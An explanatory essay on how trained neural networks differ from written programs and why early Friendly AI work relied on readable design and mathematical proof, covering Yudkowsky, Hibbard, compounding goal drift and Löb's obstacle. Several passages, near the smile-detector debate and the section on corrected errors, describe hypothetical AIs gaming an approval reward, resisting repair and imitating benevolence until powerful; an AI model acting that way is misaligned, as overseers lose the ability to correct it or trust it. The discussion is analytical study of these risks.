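# Readable code and opaque neural networks in AI-risk theory

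## Written programs and trained networks

For most of the history of computing, programmers worked out how to do a task and then wrote the method as source code, instructions that people can read and a computer can carry out. The makers of today's leading AI systems instead gather a very large number of examples and run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on those examples. They can copy and change the numbers, but they never wrote the method that the numbers encode, and for the most part they cannot say what it is.

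The difference between written programs and trained networks matters to AI-risk theory, the arguments about how advanced AI could do serious harm and how its designers might prevent it. Many early writers on the theory pictured an AI as a written program that its designers could read and prove theorems about. The contrast with a trained system is easiest to see in a simple task.

### One small task, done twice

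Suppose an accounts office wants every message about an invoice to mention the receipt too, and the other way round. It needs a program that flags any message with one of the words "invoice" and "receipt" but not the other. In the programming language Python, four lines will do:

```
def flag(message):
    has_invoice = "invoice" in message
    has_receipt = "receipt" in message
    return has_invoice != has_receipt
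```

The last line is the rule. The sign `!=` means "is not equal to", so the program flags a message that contains one word but not the other. If the office later wants to flag messages that contain both words, someone only has to replace `!=` with `and`.

Computer scientists call this task exclusive-or, and it has a long history as a test for neural networks, which are programs made of many simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, trained a network on it and printed the numbers that came out. Their inputs were bare ones and zeros. Let x₁ be 1 if the message contains "invoice" and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ do the same for "receipt". The whole trained network is then:

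```
h = s(2.2 − 6.4·x₁ − 6.4·x₂)
y = s(6.3 − 4.2·x₁ − 4.2·x₂ − 9.4·h)

where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The function s squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The value h belongs to a "hidden" unit, so called because it sits between the inputs and the output, and y is the output. The seven constants are the network's weights. (Strictly, 2.2 and 6.3 are "biases", but training sets them in the same way.)

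For a message that contains "invoice" but not "receipt", the sum for the hidden unit is 2.2 − 6.4 = −4.2, which s turns into about 0.015. The sum for the output is then 6.3 − 4.2 − 9.4 × 0.015, or about 1.96, which s turns into 0.88. The training targets were 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", so 0.88 means that the office should flag the message. The output is 0.10 with neither word and 0.11 with both. The network gets all the cases right.

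Every number is visible, but the rule "one word but not both" is not written anywhere. A patient reader can work it out. The hidden unit comes close to 1 only when both words are absent, and its weight of −9.4 then keeps the output low. When both words are present, the two weights of −4.2 keep it low instead. Rumelhart and colleagues gave this explanation themselves. They had also drawn a network for the same task by hand, with a hidden unit that switches on when both inputs are present, which is probably how most people would design it. Training produced nearly the reverse of that design.

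So a reader can recover the rule only by working backwards from the numbers, which is fairly easy with seven of them. In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that the largest networks in regular use in 2021 already had hundreds of billions of weights.

### Where the numbers come from

Cotra describes machine learning as searching through possible programs instead of writing one. A person who writes a program to play noughts and crosses well has to know how to play well. Searching for such a program requires a template with blanks in it, a way to score each candidate, and a method for improving on poor candidates. In a neural network the blanks are the weights, and their values are usually found by gradient descent, not chosen by a person.

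Gradient descent starts from small random weights. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the target, and calculates for each weight how the error would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. In symbols, each weight w changes by −η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

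For the invoice task, near-zero weights give an output of about 0.5 on every message. When the message contains only "invoice", the target is 0.9. The formula in the 1985 paper, with its learning rate of 0.5, raises the direct weight from "invoice" to the output by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. A message with both words has a target of 0.1 and lowers the same weight by 0.05, so the two corrections cancel. No setting of the direct weights alone can solve this task, so the network needs a hidden unit. That unit has no target of its own, and the training program calculates its share of the error by passing the error backwards through the connections. This step, backpropagation, was the paper's main theoretical contribution.

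The printed network took 558 sweeps through the four possible inputs to train. Rumelhart and colleagues repeated the exercise hundreds of times, sometimes with two hidden units, which gave a different set of weights. Training got stuck on a wrong answer only twice. The procedure is reliable here, but it does not produce one standard solution that a reader could learn to recognise.

### Training code, weights and activations

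People sometimes say that an AI's makers can read its code, and sometimes that they cannot. Both can be true, because "code" may refer to quite different things.

The training code, which carries out gradient descent, is ordinary source code and can be short. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT. The file includes the network's layout, the gradient calculation and the training loop, and Karpathy says everything beyond it is for efficiency. A student could read the whole file in an afternoon and learn exactly how the weights are adjusted, but would still not know how a large model trained this way answers a question about chemistry.

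That depends on the weights, the numbers set during training. They stay fixed while the finished model handles a request. The activations are temporary values that the network computes anew for each input. In the invoice example, they are the 0.015 at the hidden unit and the 0.88 at the output.

People write the code that trains a neural network, but the training process sets the weights, and the computer calculates the activations afresh each time the network runs. Karpathy reported in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0* that he had tried writing weights himself and found it "kind of hard". In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, the philosophers Duede and Davey (2024) similarly call the training procedure transparent and the trained network opaque. They grant that the weights can be inspected, but only in a "numerically trivial sense".

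Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which a compiler usually translates into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that few people can follow. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens a network's weights to such a binary and its activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. Binaries are also hard to read, and engineers sometimes reverse-engineer them, but a binary normally has source code behind it, with named variables and perhaps comments explaining each part. With a neural network, as Olah said in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, there was "never anything like source code in the middle". Training goes straight from the objective to the weights. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts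 of a large language model* (2025) that its models come out of training with strategies that their developers don't understand.

People still shape the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of making a general-purpose model, all of which involve human choices. Developers collect and filter the data, then run a long first phase of training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then train the model further, often by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. They also surround the finished model with conventional software, such as filters that block harmful requests. A commercial AI product is therefore part written program and part trained network, and a designer can read and check the written part like any other program.

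The claim that people write the training code is becoming less reliable. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment by Karpathy in which an AI agent adjusted the training code of another, much smaller model. The agent's output was still source code that a person could read.

### Testing a program and proving it correct

People can gain confidence in a program by reading it, testing it or proving it correct. Testing and proof both need a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. Writing one is harder than it looks. The four-line program misses a message that begins "Invoice enclosed", because Python treats a capital letter as a different character. If the specification mentions only the lower-case "invoice", the program meets it, but the office still loses track of its receipts.

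Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. The toy network has only four possible inputs, so testing all four also proves that it meets its specification. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes the same point about any function with a finite set of inputs.

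Exhaustive testing rarely helps in practice. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years, so any feasible set of tests covers almost none of them. Dijkstra concluded, in a well-known remark, that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

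A famous bug shows how a failure can hide from tests. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. If `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part still under search, the textbook line for the middle is:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

Suppose a programmer tests this on a thousand lists of up to a million entries each, and it passes every time. But many programs store such positions as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In a list of two billion entries, `low` may reach 1.2 billion while `high` is 1.5 billion. Their sum is too large to store, so it wraps round to a negative number and the program tries to read an entry at a negative position.

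A proof that accounted for the 32-bit limit would have failed at this line, because `low + high` can exceed the limit even when `low` and `high` are each within it. The repaired line, `mid = low + (high − low) / 2`, can be proved never to exceed the limit. Since `low` is at least 0 and no greater than `high`, the difference is within the limit, and adding half of it to `low` never gives more than `high`. This proof covers every list the program could receive, including those too big for anyone to have tried.

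In *Extra, Extra* (2006), the software engineer Joshua Bloch recalled his shock on learning that a binary search with this bug came from *Programming Pearls*, a respected 1986 textbook whose author, Jon Bentley, had proved the program correct and tested it. The proof worked for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. *A Survey of Binary Search* records a long argument afterwards about whether the fault lay in the algorithm or in the integer type. Either way, a proof covers only what its author included in the description of the program and the machine, and this limitation becomes much more serious when the author must describe the world an AI acts in.

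The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the program is written. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, Dijkstra compared two ways of reasoning about a program with N choices in a row, each of the form "if this, do A, otherwise do B". Working out what each choice accomplishes and then reasoning about those results takes about 3N steps, while following every route through the program separately takes N × 2ᴺ. For thirty choices, that is 90 steps against some 32 billion. Dijkstra concluded that programmers should write programs in a form that makes the proof manageable, and in a few difficult cases he worked out the proof first and derived the program from it.

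Gradient descent lowers a network's error on the training examples, but nothing in the basic procedure rewards weights that fall into parts a person could reason about one at a time. A trained network is still a definite mathematical object, so somebody can state a theorem about it and try to prove it. But it has no author who understood the program and could have shaped it to suit the proof. Early work on Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to have and keep benevolent goals, counted on having such an author, because its safety plan relied on reading a program and proving things about it.

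## What early Friendly AI work assumed designers would know

Yudkowsky (2001) set out the idea of Friendly AI at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He worked for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Over the next seven years he returned to the subject in a paper on general intelligence, a book chapter on catastrophic risk and a long series of blog posts.

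People who look back on this work often say it assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand and could therefore read it. That summary runs together four claims:

- Designers write down the facts that the AI knows.
- Designers understand how the AI forms and stores its beliefs.
- The AI's goals sit in a part of the program that designers can point to.
- When the AI rewrites itself, designers can follow what changes and what stays the same.

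Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, a simple spam filter that counts words learns all its facts from data, but its author fully understands how it learns. Yudkowsky mostly rejected the claim about facts. He made the other three, with more qualifications than the usual summary includes.

### Facts, and how the AI learns them

Some AI researchers tried to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by writing the facts down. The best-known attempt was Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which the economist Robin Hanson defended and Yudkowsky attacked when they argued about the future of AI on a shared blog. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008), lists five ways in which people persuade themselves that they can build an AI without understanding intelligence, including typing in a huge number of common-sense facts.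 He had been harsher in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), where he called semantic networks, which store knowledge as labelled links between concepts, "poisonous to AI research".

Yudkowsky wanted designers to understand inference instead. In a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, he imagined that Charles Babbage had lived before Copernicus and that programmers of that age had somehow built a general AI. The programmers would have believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, but their AI could have stopped believing it. They would have needed to know the mathematics of probability, but the AI could have worked out the astronomy itself.

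When Hanson asked how much an AI would have to know at the start, Yudkowsky answered that it would need less built-in information than a human baby, and that most of this would be priors, the starting assumptions that shape how a learner responds to evidence. The first version would also have to use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, to update its beliefs, since merely storing the formula would be no use. Hanson called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture "pure fantasy", and thought that an AI would have to inherit a great deal of what people already know. Today's language models, which train on enormous amounts of human writing, support Hanson's view that AI would need to inherit human knowledge. However, he expected AI builders to accumulate that knowledge by sharing standardised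 pieces, whereas language models absorbed it through a general learning procedure.

The early texts give much less reason to expect that anyone could read an AI's beliefs once it had formed them. In the same debate, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to trade knowledge with each other. If two of them learned about apples separately, he wrote, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". His point was about economics, but it applies to designers too, since someone who understood the learning method perfectly could still open the AI's memory and find concepts in a format nobody had designed.

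### Goals, and how they survive a rewrite

*Creating Friendly AI*, subtitled "The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures", claims throughout that goals have an identifiable place. Yudkowsky did not want a list of approved actions. He wrote that a Friendly AI would not need explicit instructions for every situation, and he considered this close to the definition of intelligence.

Yudkowsky illustrated the alternative with an imaginary planet where the Dexters and the Sinisters fight over whether to drive on the right or the left. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, which could be tested. A Friendly traffic controller would keep the goal of reducing accidents and choose the side based on the evidence. In the 2006 chapter, he made the same argument about an AI programmed to bring about communism. Its programmers would have fixed a means, when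 they should have given the AI their end and let it find out how to achieve it.

Both examples require the AI to store or compute its beliefs separately from its goals, so that new evidence can change the beliefs without changing the goals. A programmer can write a program that way, but gradient descent doesn't enforce this separation.

Yudkowsky became stricter about self-revision over time. In 2001 he was fairly relaxed about it, and imagined a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher found a better philosophy for building such AIs, this one would redesign itself accordingly. Such an AI is bound to change in ways its makers didn't foresee. Five years later Yudkowsky (2006) told a critic by email that he no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and had moved on to "higher standards".

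In his chapter from the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that Friendly AI, as he now proposed it, needed repeated cycles of self-improvement that "precisely preserve a stable optimization target", meaning that each new version of the program must have exactly the same goal as the last. Designers of a self-rewriting AI would be sure of the next version's goal but unable to predict its contents. Similarly, a programmer who wants a chess program to play better than she does has to write a search for winning moves. She can't know which moves the program will find, but she still knows that it is searching for winning moves. Yudkowsky thought that being this sure of an AI's goal required something close to proof.

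### Neural networks in the early texts

Yudkowsky concluded at the time that a designer who needs all this cannot use just any method. In the 2006 chapter he called neural networks opaque. He wrote that the user has no idea how the network reaches its decisions, and that nobody can easily change this because the people who developed the technique were not thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. He also objected to evolutionary programming, which produces code by random variation and selection. His concern was that such code may do something else besides what its makers asked for, even though it usually does what they asked under the conditions they tested.

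He then described a "nightmare scenario" in which the field has mature, powerful, public techniques that can produce an unfriendly AI but not a friendly one. Researchers would have to redo three decades of work to get out of it.

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a more everyday version of the complaint in their chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They imagine a bank using machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program never sees an applicant's race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the program is a complicated neural network, the bank may find it nearly impossible to work out why. A decision tree would be easier to inspect because it sorts applicants by a series of simple questions. An auditor could read them and might discover that the program relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

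A decision tree also learns from data, and no programmer at the bank wrote the rule about addresses. So Bostrom and Yudkowsky were distinguishing learned systems by whether an auditor can read them. Their distinction doesn't answer the harder question of whether anything as readable as a decision tree could do what large networks now do.

### The tank detector and the smile detector

Yudkowsky used an already old story to show how training can go wrong. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers collected 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and tested it on the other half. It classified every photograph correctly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network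 had learned to recognise the weather.

The story probably never happened. Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that he could not find a first-hand report. Fraser (1998), who wrote one of the versions he cited, also suspected it was apocryphal but thought it perfectly illustrated the trouble with neural networks. Fraser wrote that a trained net with more than a few dozen neurons is "virtually impossible to analyze".

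*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, collects versions of the story going back to 1992. In some, the network separates American tanks from Russian ones. In others it picks up the angle of the shadows, and in Marvin Minsky's version the two rolls of film had been developed differently. Branwen traces the story to a conference in the 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about a network trained on pictures of tanks. Fredkin suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, and his suggestion seems to have been retold as an expensive military failure. According to Branwen, the researchers had prepared their photographs to avoid that problem.

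Still, holding back half the photographs for a test cannot reveal an accidental pattern that both halves share. Branwen accepts this, but thinks the legend exaggerates how much it matters for modern networks and distracts from the larger danger of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

Yudkowsky used the story to introduce that larger danger. He was criticising a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in which simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiles would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence whose values came from that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

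In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this drama rather than argument. He argued that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns to get more reward, with one particular kind of neural network. He also objected that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. In a June email, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky whether he thought reinforcement learning would fail to produce intelligence or would produce intelligence without friendliness.

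Yudkowsky answered that the contradiction disappears once one asks which part of the system makes the mistake. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it does not review its code as instructions that it could reject. In his scenario, the machine cannot make molecular smileys while it is weak, so its training includes no example showing that they don't count. By the time it can make them, it is too powerful for anyone to correct. This is a good reply to the charge of stupidity, since a machine may understand what its makers meant and still have different values. It is weaker as a proof that the failure must occur, because it describes one scenario and Hibbard was entitled to ask for a general demonstration.

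Hibbard gave up the hard-wiring and proposed instead that the machine should keep relearning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reward. Yudkowsky replied that it might then build tiny speakers that say "Good job!". He returned to the dispute two years later in the blog post *Magical Categories*.

Hibbard wrote that reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and pointed out that Yudkowsky made the same separation. Despite their tone, then, both men expected an AI's goals to be a separate part of the system. Hibbard was content to let training determine those goals, but Yudkowsky wanted designers to understand what went into them.

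### Forecast or requirement?

The leading AI systems are now opaque networks, so if readable design was a forecast of how people would build advanced AI, it was wrong. It may instead have been a requirement for building such an AI safely, in which case the field has ignored it and the warning has come true.

The strongest evidence for a forecast comes from 2002, when Yudkowsky wrote in *Levels of Organization* that evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight, whereas the human designers of AI could plan ahead. They would probably begin with a set of primitive subsystems "already designed to form a functioning supersystem". He complained that AI researchers kept returning to tools, including neural networks, that could run on their own without much designed complexity behind them, and he argued that such tools were no substitute for intelligence.

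As a prediction, this was wrong. Karpathy's 200-line program contains the essentials of how a GPT learns, and it is the kind of stand-alone tool that Yudkowsky thought would never be enough. He did add that a neural network could be trained on any problem with a shallow enough gradient "relative to available computing power", a qualification that mattered much more than he supposed.

By 2006, Friendly AI writing treats designers' understanding of their systems as a requirement. Someone who assumed that designers would have this understanding would have no reason to describe a nightmare in which they don't. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* opens with a conversation in which a man praises neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance is a fact about the person who is ignorant, so it can't be what makes the networks work. He adds that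 even if someone built an AI that way, they would have no grounds to expect a good outcome. Hanson also took him to be stating a requirement. In his summary, Yudkowsky saw little choice but to design a "theoretically clean" architecture whose values would stay predictable as the AI grew powerful.

So both readings are right about some of the texts. The forecast failed, but that doesn't refute the requirement, because engineers can build a system without meeting a condition for its safety. The success of opaque networks shows that AI companies have not met Yudkowsky's condition, but it doesn't settle whether they needed to meet it to make AI safe.

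### Did Yudkowsky expect neural networks to fail?

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where much of this writing appeared, have argued for years about what Yudkowsky expected from neural networks. They care because his warnings depend partly on his judgement about how AI will develop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's critics can quote many of his dismissive remarks about neural networks. "I'm no fan of neurons," he wrote in one early comment. In a 2008 post he mocked people who were still promoting neural networks as a revolution after thirty years. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* lists five proposals he considered dubious, the first of which is to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run "the most advanced available neural network algorithms" on it. He granted that only two of the five, copying a human brain and simulating evolution, would eventually work.

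The same post compares AI to flight. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can easily build a flying machine if all they know is that birds somehow fly; they need the concept of aerodynamic lift. One critic replied that the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke held it up. Much earlier, when MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion, another reader pointed out in the only comment that machine learning "routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand", and that these algorithms work and outperform other methods.

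Yudkowsky's defenders quote other lines, often from the same pages. He introduced his verdict on the five proposals by saying that the belief behind them was "not necessarily false". After the joke about thirty years of failure, he added that he drew no particular conclusion from it. He also criticized the rival tradition, old-fashioned symbolic AI, which works by applying written rules to symbols. In the same 2008 post, he wrote that it would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. And he admired a robot that ran on a neural network of about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, because its builders knew how it worked.

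The quotations show that Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that anyone would reach general intelligence by enlarging networks they did not understand, though he never called it impossible. Some defenders suggest that he privately foresaw the success of neural networks and kept quiet for safety's sake. Nothing in the record supports this, and the mockery is hard to reconcile with it. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he was wrong about neural networks, but his doubts lasted a long time. In 2021 he said that the progress of the GPT models had not convinced him that simply enlarging them would reach human performance, and a critic's 2023 essay, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, still describes him as doubtful that current methods would scale to general intelligence.

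One popular piece of evidence came from a forum writer, who recalled Yudkowsky saying in a Facebook exchange around 2016 that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to succeed. In January 2026, the writer found the old comments and told readers to treat the recollection as unreliable.

In perhaps the most telling passage, on evolution, Yudkowsky accepted that blind search could produce a mind nobody had designed, given enough computing power, and guessed that this might take a computer the size of the Moon. Gradient descent is also a search that needs no understanding of the result, but it turned out to need vastly less computing power. Yudkowsky was right that such a search could work but badly overestimated how much computation it would need, and the lower requirement decided which kind of AI people built.

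A MIRI employee replied to such criticism in 2025 by arguing that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was never central to Yudkowsky's case. In this view, a powerful AI would be very hard to make safe even if its designers understood every part, and opacity makes the task harder. If so, Yudkowsky's warning doesn't depend on the failed forecast, but the link between safety and readable design is also weaker. The early plan would then have required more from designers than understanding every part, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues looked for it in mathematical proof.

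## Why the classical plan needed proofs, and what the proofs required

Engineers usually test their products, repair what breaks and allow a margin for error, rather than prove that the products are safe. Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought this approach would fail for an AI that rewrites its own program, because the AI might make a very long series of changes and a single bad one could be permanent.

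### How small risks add up

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that improves itself goes through a large number of rewrites.
2. Each rewrite has some chance of changing the AI's goal, and over many rewrites these chances add up.
3. Testing cannot make the chance per rewrite small enough.
4. Proof can, so the AI should make a rewrite only after proving that it preserves the goal.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues imagined an AI that has to make a million consecutive code changes without a catastrophe.

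If each rewrite of an AI has a chance p of changing its goal, the goal survives n rewrites with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the goal has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 rewrites. For a 99% chance of surviving a million rewrites, p could be no more than about one in 100 million.

Testing can't establish a number that small. By a common statistical rule, if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The designers would need about 300 million successful trial rewrites, all judged correctly, before they let the AI make its million real ones. The trials would also have to resemble the real conditions. In Yudkowsky's story about the smile detector, the AI's mistake appears only once it is powerful enough to make molecular smiley faces, so earlier tests would miss it.

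A proof checker can test every step of a long proof mechanically. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints a comment from 2005 in which Yudkowsky argued that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure". His model was computer processor design. No known algorithm could prove a whole processor design correct by itself, but a machine could verify the proof when people chose the intermediate steps. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct in the same way.

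The proofs would cover only what the AI tries to do. Yudkowsky and colleagues reasoned that because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, designers might be able to prove how a program running on it will choose its actions and rewrite itself. They did not expect anyone to prove what effects those actions would have in the world. Similarly, a programmer can know that her chess program searches for winning moves without knowing that it will win.

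### Linked errors and corrected errors

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that each rewrite's chance of going wrong is independent of the others and that nobody repairs a bad one. The result changes a great deal if either assumption is false.

Suppose the only risk is that the AI's method of checking its rewrites is faulty. There is a 99% chance that the method is sound and never passes a bad rewrite, and a 1% chance that it is faulty and passes one immediately. The total risk is 1% after the first rewrite, as before, but it is still 1% after 500. Proof was supposed to link errors in this way, since every rewrite would depend on the same axioms and checker. The fact that errors can be linked is therefore no objection to Yudkowsky, but ways of linking them other than proof might also work.

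In an online discussion of the argument, one participant suggested a statistical approach. It gives the AI's goal a score from 0 (lost for good) to 1 (intact) and assumes that no rewrite lowers the expected score. If the score starts at 0.99, the chance that it ever reaches 0 is at most 1%, however many rewrites follow. The mathematics is correct, but other participants replied that the approach mostly restates the problem. Somebody would still have to find such a score and show that rewrites don't lower it on average, and test results wouldn't support that claim in conditions unlike the tested ones.

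Correcting bad rewrites also helps. If overseers catch and undo nine out of ten, the effective risk per rewrite falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the goal has about a 61% chance of surviving 500 rewrites. If they catch and undo 99 out of 100, the chance is about 95%.

Yudkowsky and colleagues had a reason to doubt that overseers could repair a flawed AI. They compared a well-designed AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. An AI with a good goal would likewise avoid rewrites that it expected to spoil that goal. But an AI whose goal has already gone wrong has the same reason to resist repair, and they warned that it might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. The compounding argument is therefore strong for an AI that makes thousands of rewrites faster than anyone can inspect or reverse them, but much weaker for a slow series of versions that people can examine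 and discard.

### What a proof can miss

MIRI itself warned against expecting too much from proofs, using examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system would be as hard as factoring a very large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice could break the system much more easily. Rabin's assumptions about the attacker had left out this kind of attack. In 2007 cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of its security. The proof contained an error, and two years later another group showed that the scheme was easy to break.

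A proof about a Friendly AI could fail in both ways. MIRI also thought that "friendly" would be much harder to define exactly than "secure" or "safe", because defining it requires a good deal of philosophy. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", although Yudkowsky had written of a "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008. They also didn't expect to verify an entire AI. Designers might build only its top layer of control in a form suited to proof.

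MIRI summed up its position in the slogan "If we prove it correct, it might work," adding that without a proof it definitely won't. The compounding argument shows only that an unproved AI is likely to lose its goal over a long enough run of independent, uncorrected rewrites, which doesn't establish that every unproved AI fails.

### The trouble with trusting one's own proofs

Even a designer who accepted these limits had to work out how an AI could approve its successors by proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simpler agent in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next. They found that the obvious design does not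 tile.

The agent in this design has a proof system T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. T includes Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, by some exact definition of "safe". It then considers building a successor that finds proofs faster but follows the same rule. The parent can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, because to predict them all it would already have to be as capable as the successor. It needs a general argument. If □φ means "T proves φ", the natural argument is:

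1. The successor takes an action b only if □(b is safe). The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. If □(b is safe), then b is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

Line 2 looks harmless, since it only expresses confidence in T. But the parent acts on proofs in T, so it has to prove line 2 in T for every action the successor might take. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why it can't do this safely:

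**Löb's theorem.** If T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ.

Let φ be "cutting the hospital's power is safe". If T proves line 2 for this action, then by Löb's theorem T also proves φ. The same argument works for any other action. An agent that could prove its successor trustworthy in this general way could therefore prove any action safe, so its safety rule would forbid nothing.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Logicians have a standard method of constructing such sentences in arithmetic. Each line below is something T can prove:

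```
1.  L ↔ (□L → φ)     by the construction of L
2.  □L → □φ          a proof of L can be extended to a proof of φ
3.  □φ → φ           the assumption of the theorem
4.  □L → φ           from 2 and 3
5.  L                from 1 and 4
6.  □L               because line 5 has just proved L
7.  φ                from 4 and 6
```

Line 2 holds because T can check its own proofs. If T proves L, it also proves □L, the statement that a proof of L exists. L and □L together give φ.

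Everything T proves may be true, and people may have excellent grounds for believing so, but T cannot prove this about itself in general. If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then "□φ → φ" is the claim that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Partial escapes

One workaround is for the parent to use a stronger proof system than its successor. Logicians can add to any system T an axiom stating that T's proofs of safety are correct. A parent that reasons in this larger system can approve a successor that reasons in T. But the successor lacks the extra axiom, so its own successor must use a still weaker system. An AI that starts with 500 such axioms can approve 500 generations, each with weaker logic than the last, even though the goal was self-improvement.

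Herreshoff found an endless sequence of systems in which each trusts the next, so the axioms never run out. This "waterfall" has the opposite fault, which *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button, today or on any later day. The agent can prove that tomorrow's version will act only in ways that ensure somebody presses it. It can therefore prove that leaving the button alone today meets the goal. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

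Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also described a design, later known as model polymorphism, that avoids both faults by treating the parent and its successor as agents at different times. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems drawn up after a MIRI workshop in the summer of 2015, describes the limits of this design too. An agent of this type trusts an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one, so it might watch a copy work through the same problem it faces and still be unable to adopt the copy's answer.

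Most of the designs also can't rely on theorems they have written down. If an agent proves a difficult theorem φ, records it and comes back a week later, it can conclude from the note only that φ is provable (□φ). Löb's theorem blocks the step from □φ to φ, so the agent has to prove the theorem again. Many agents with a strict safety rule would also choose to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe tomorrow. *Vingean Reflection* calls this the AI suicide problem. The waterfall agents avoid it only by rewriting themselves whenever they examine their own code.

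Fallenstein and Soares had named the subject earlier that year after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a self-improving agent must reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, but the usual mathematical model of rational choice, expected-utility maximisation, doesn't allow for this. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that use formal proofs because these were the best available model of such reasoning, though they thought real agents were unlikely ever to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

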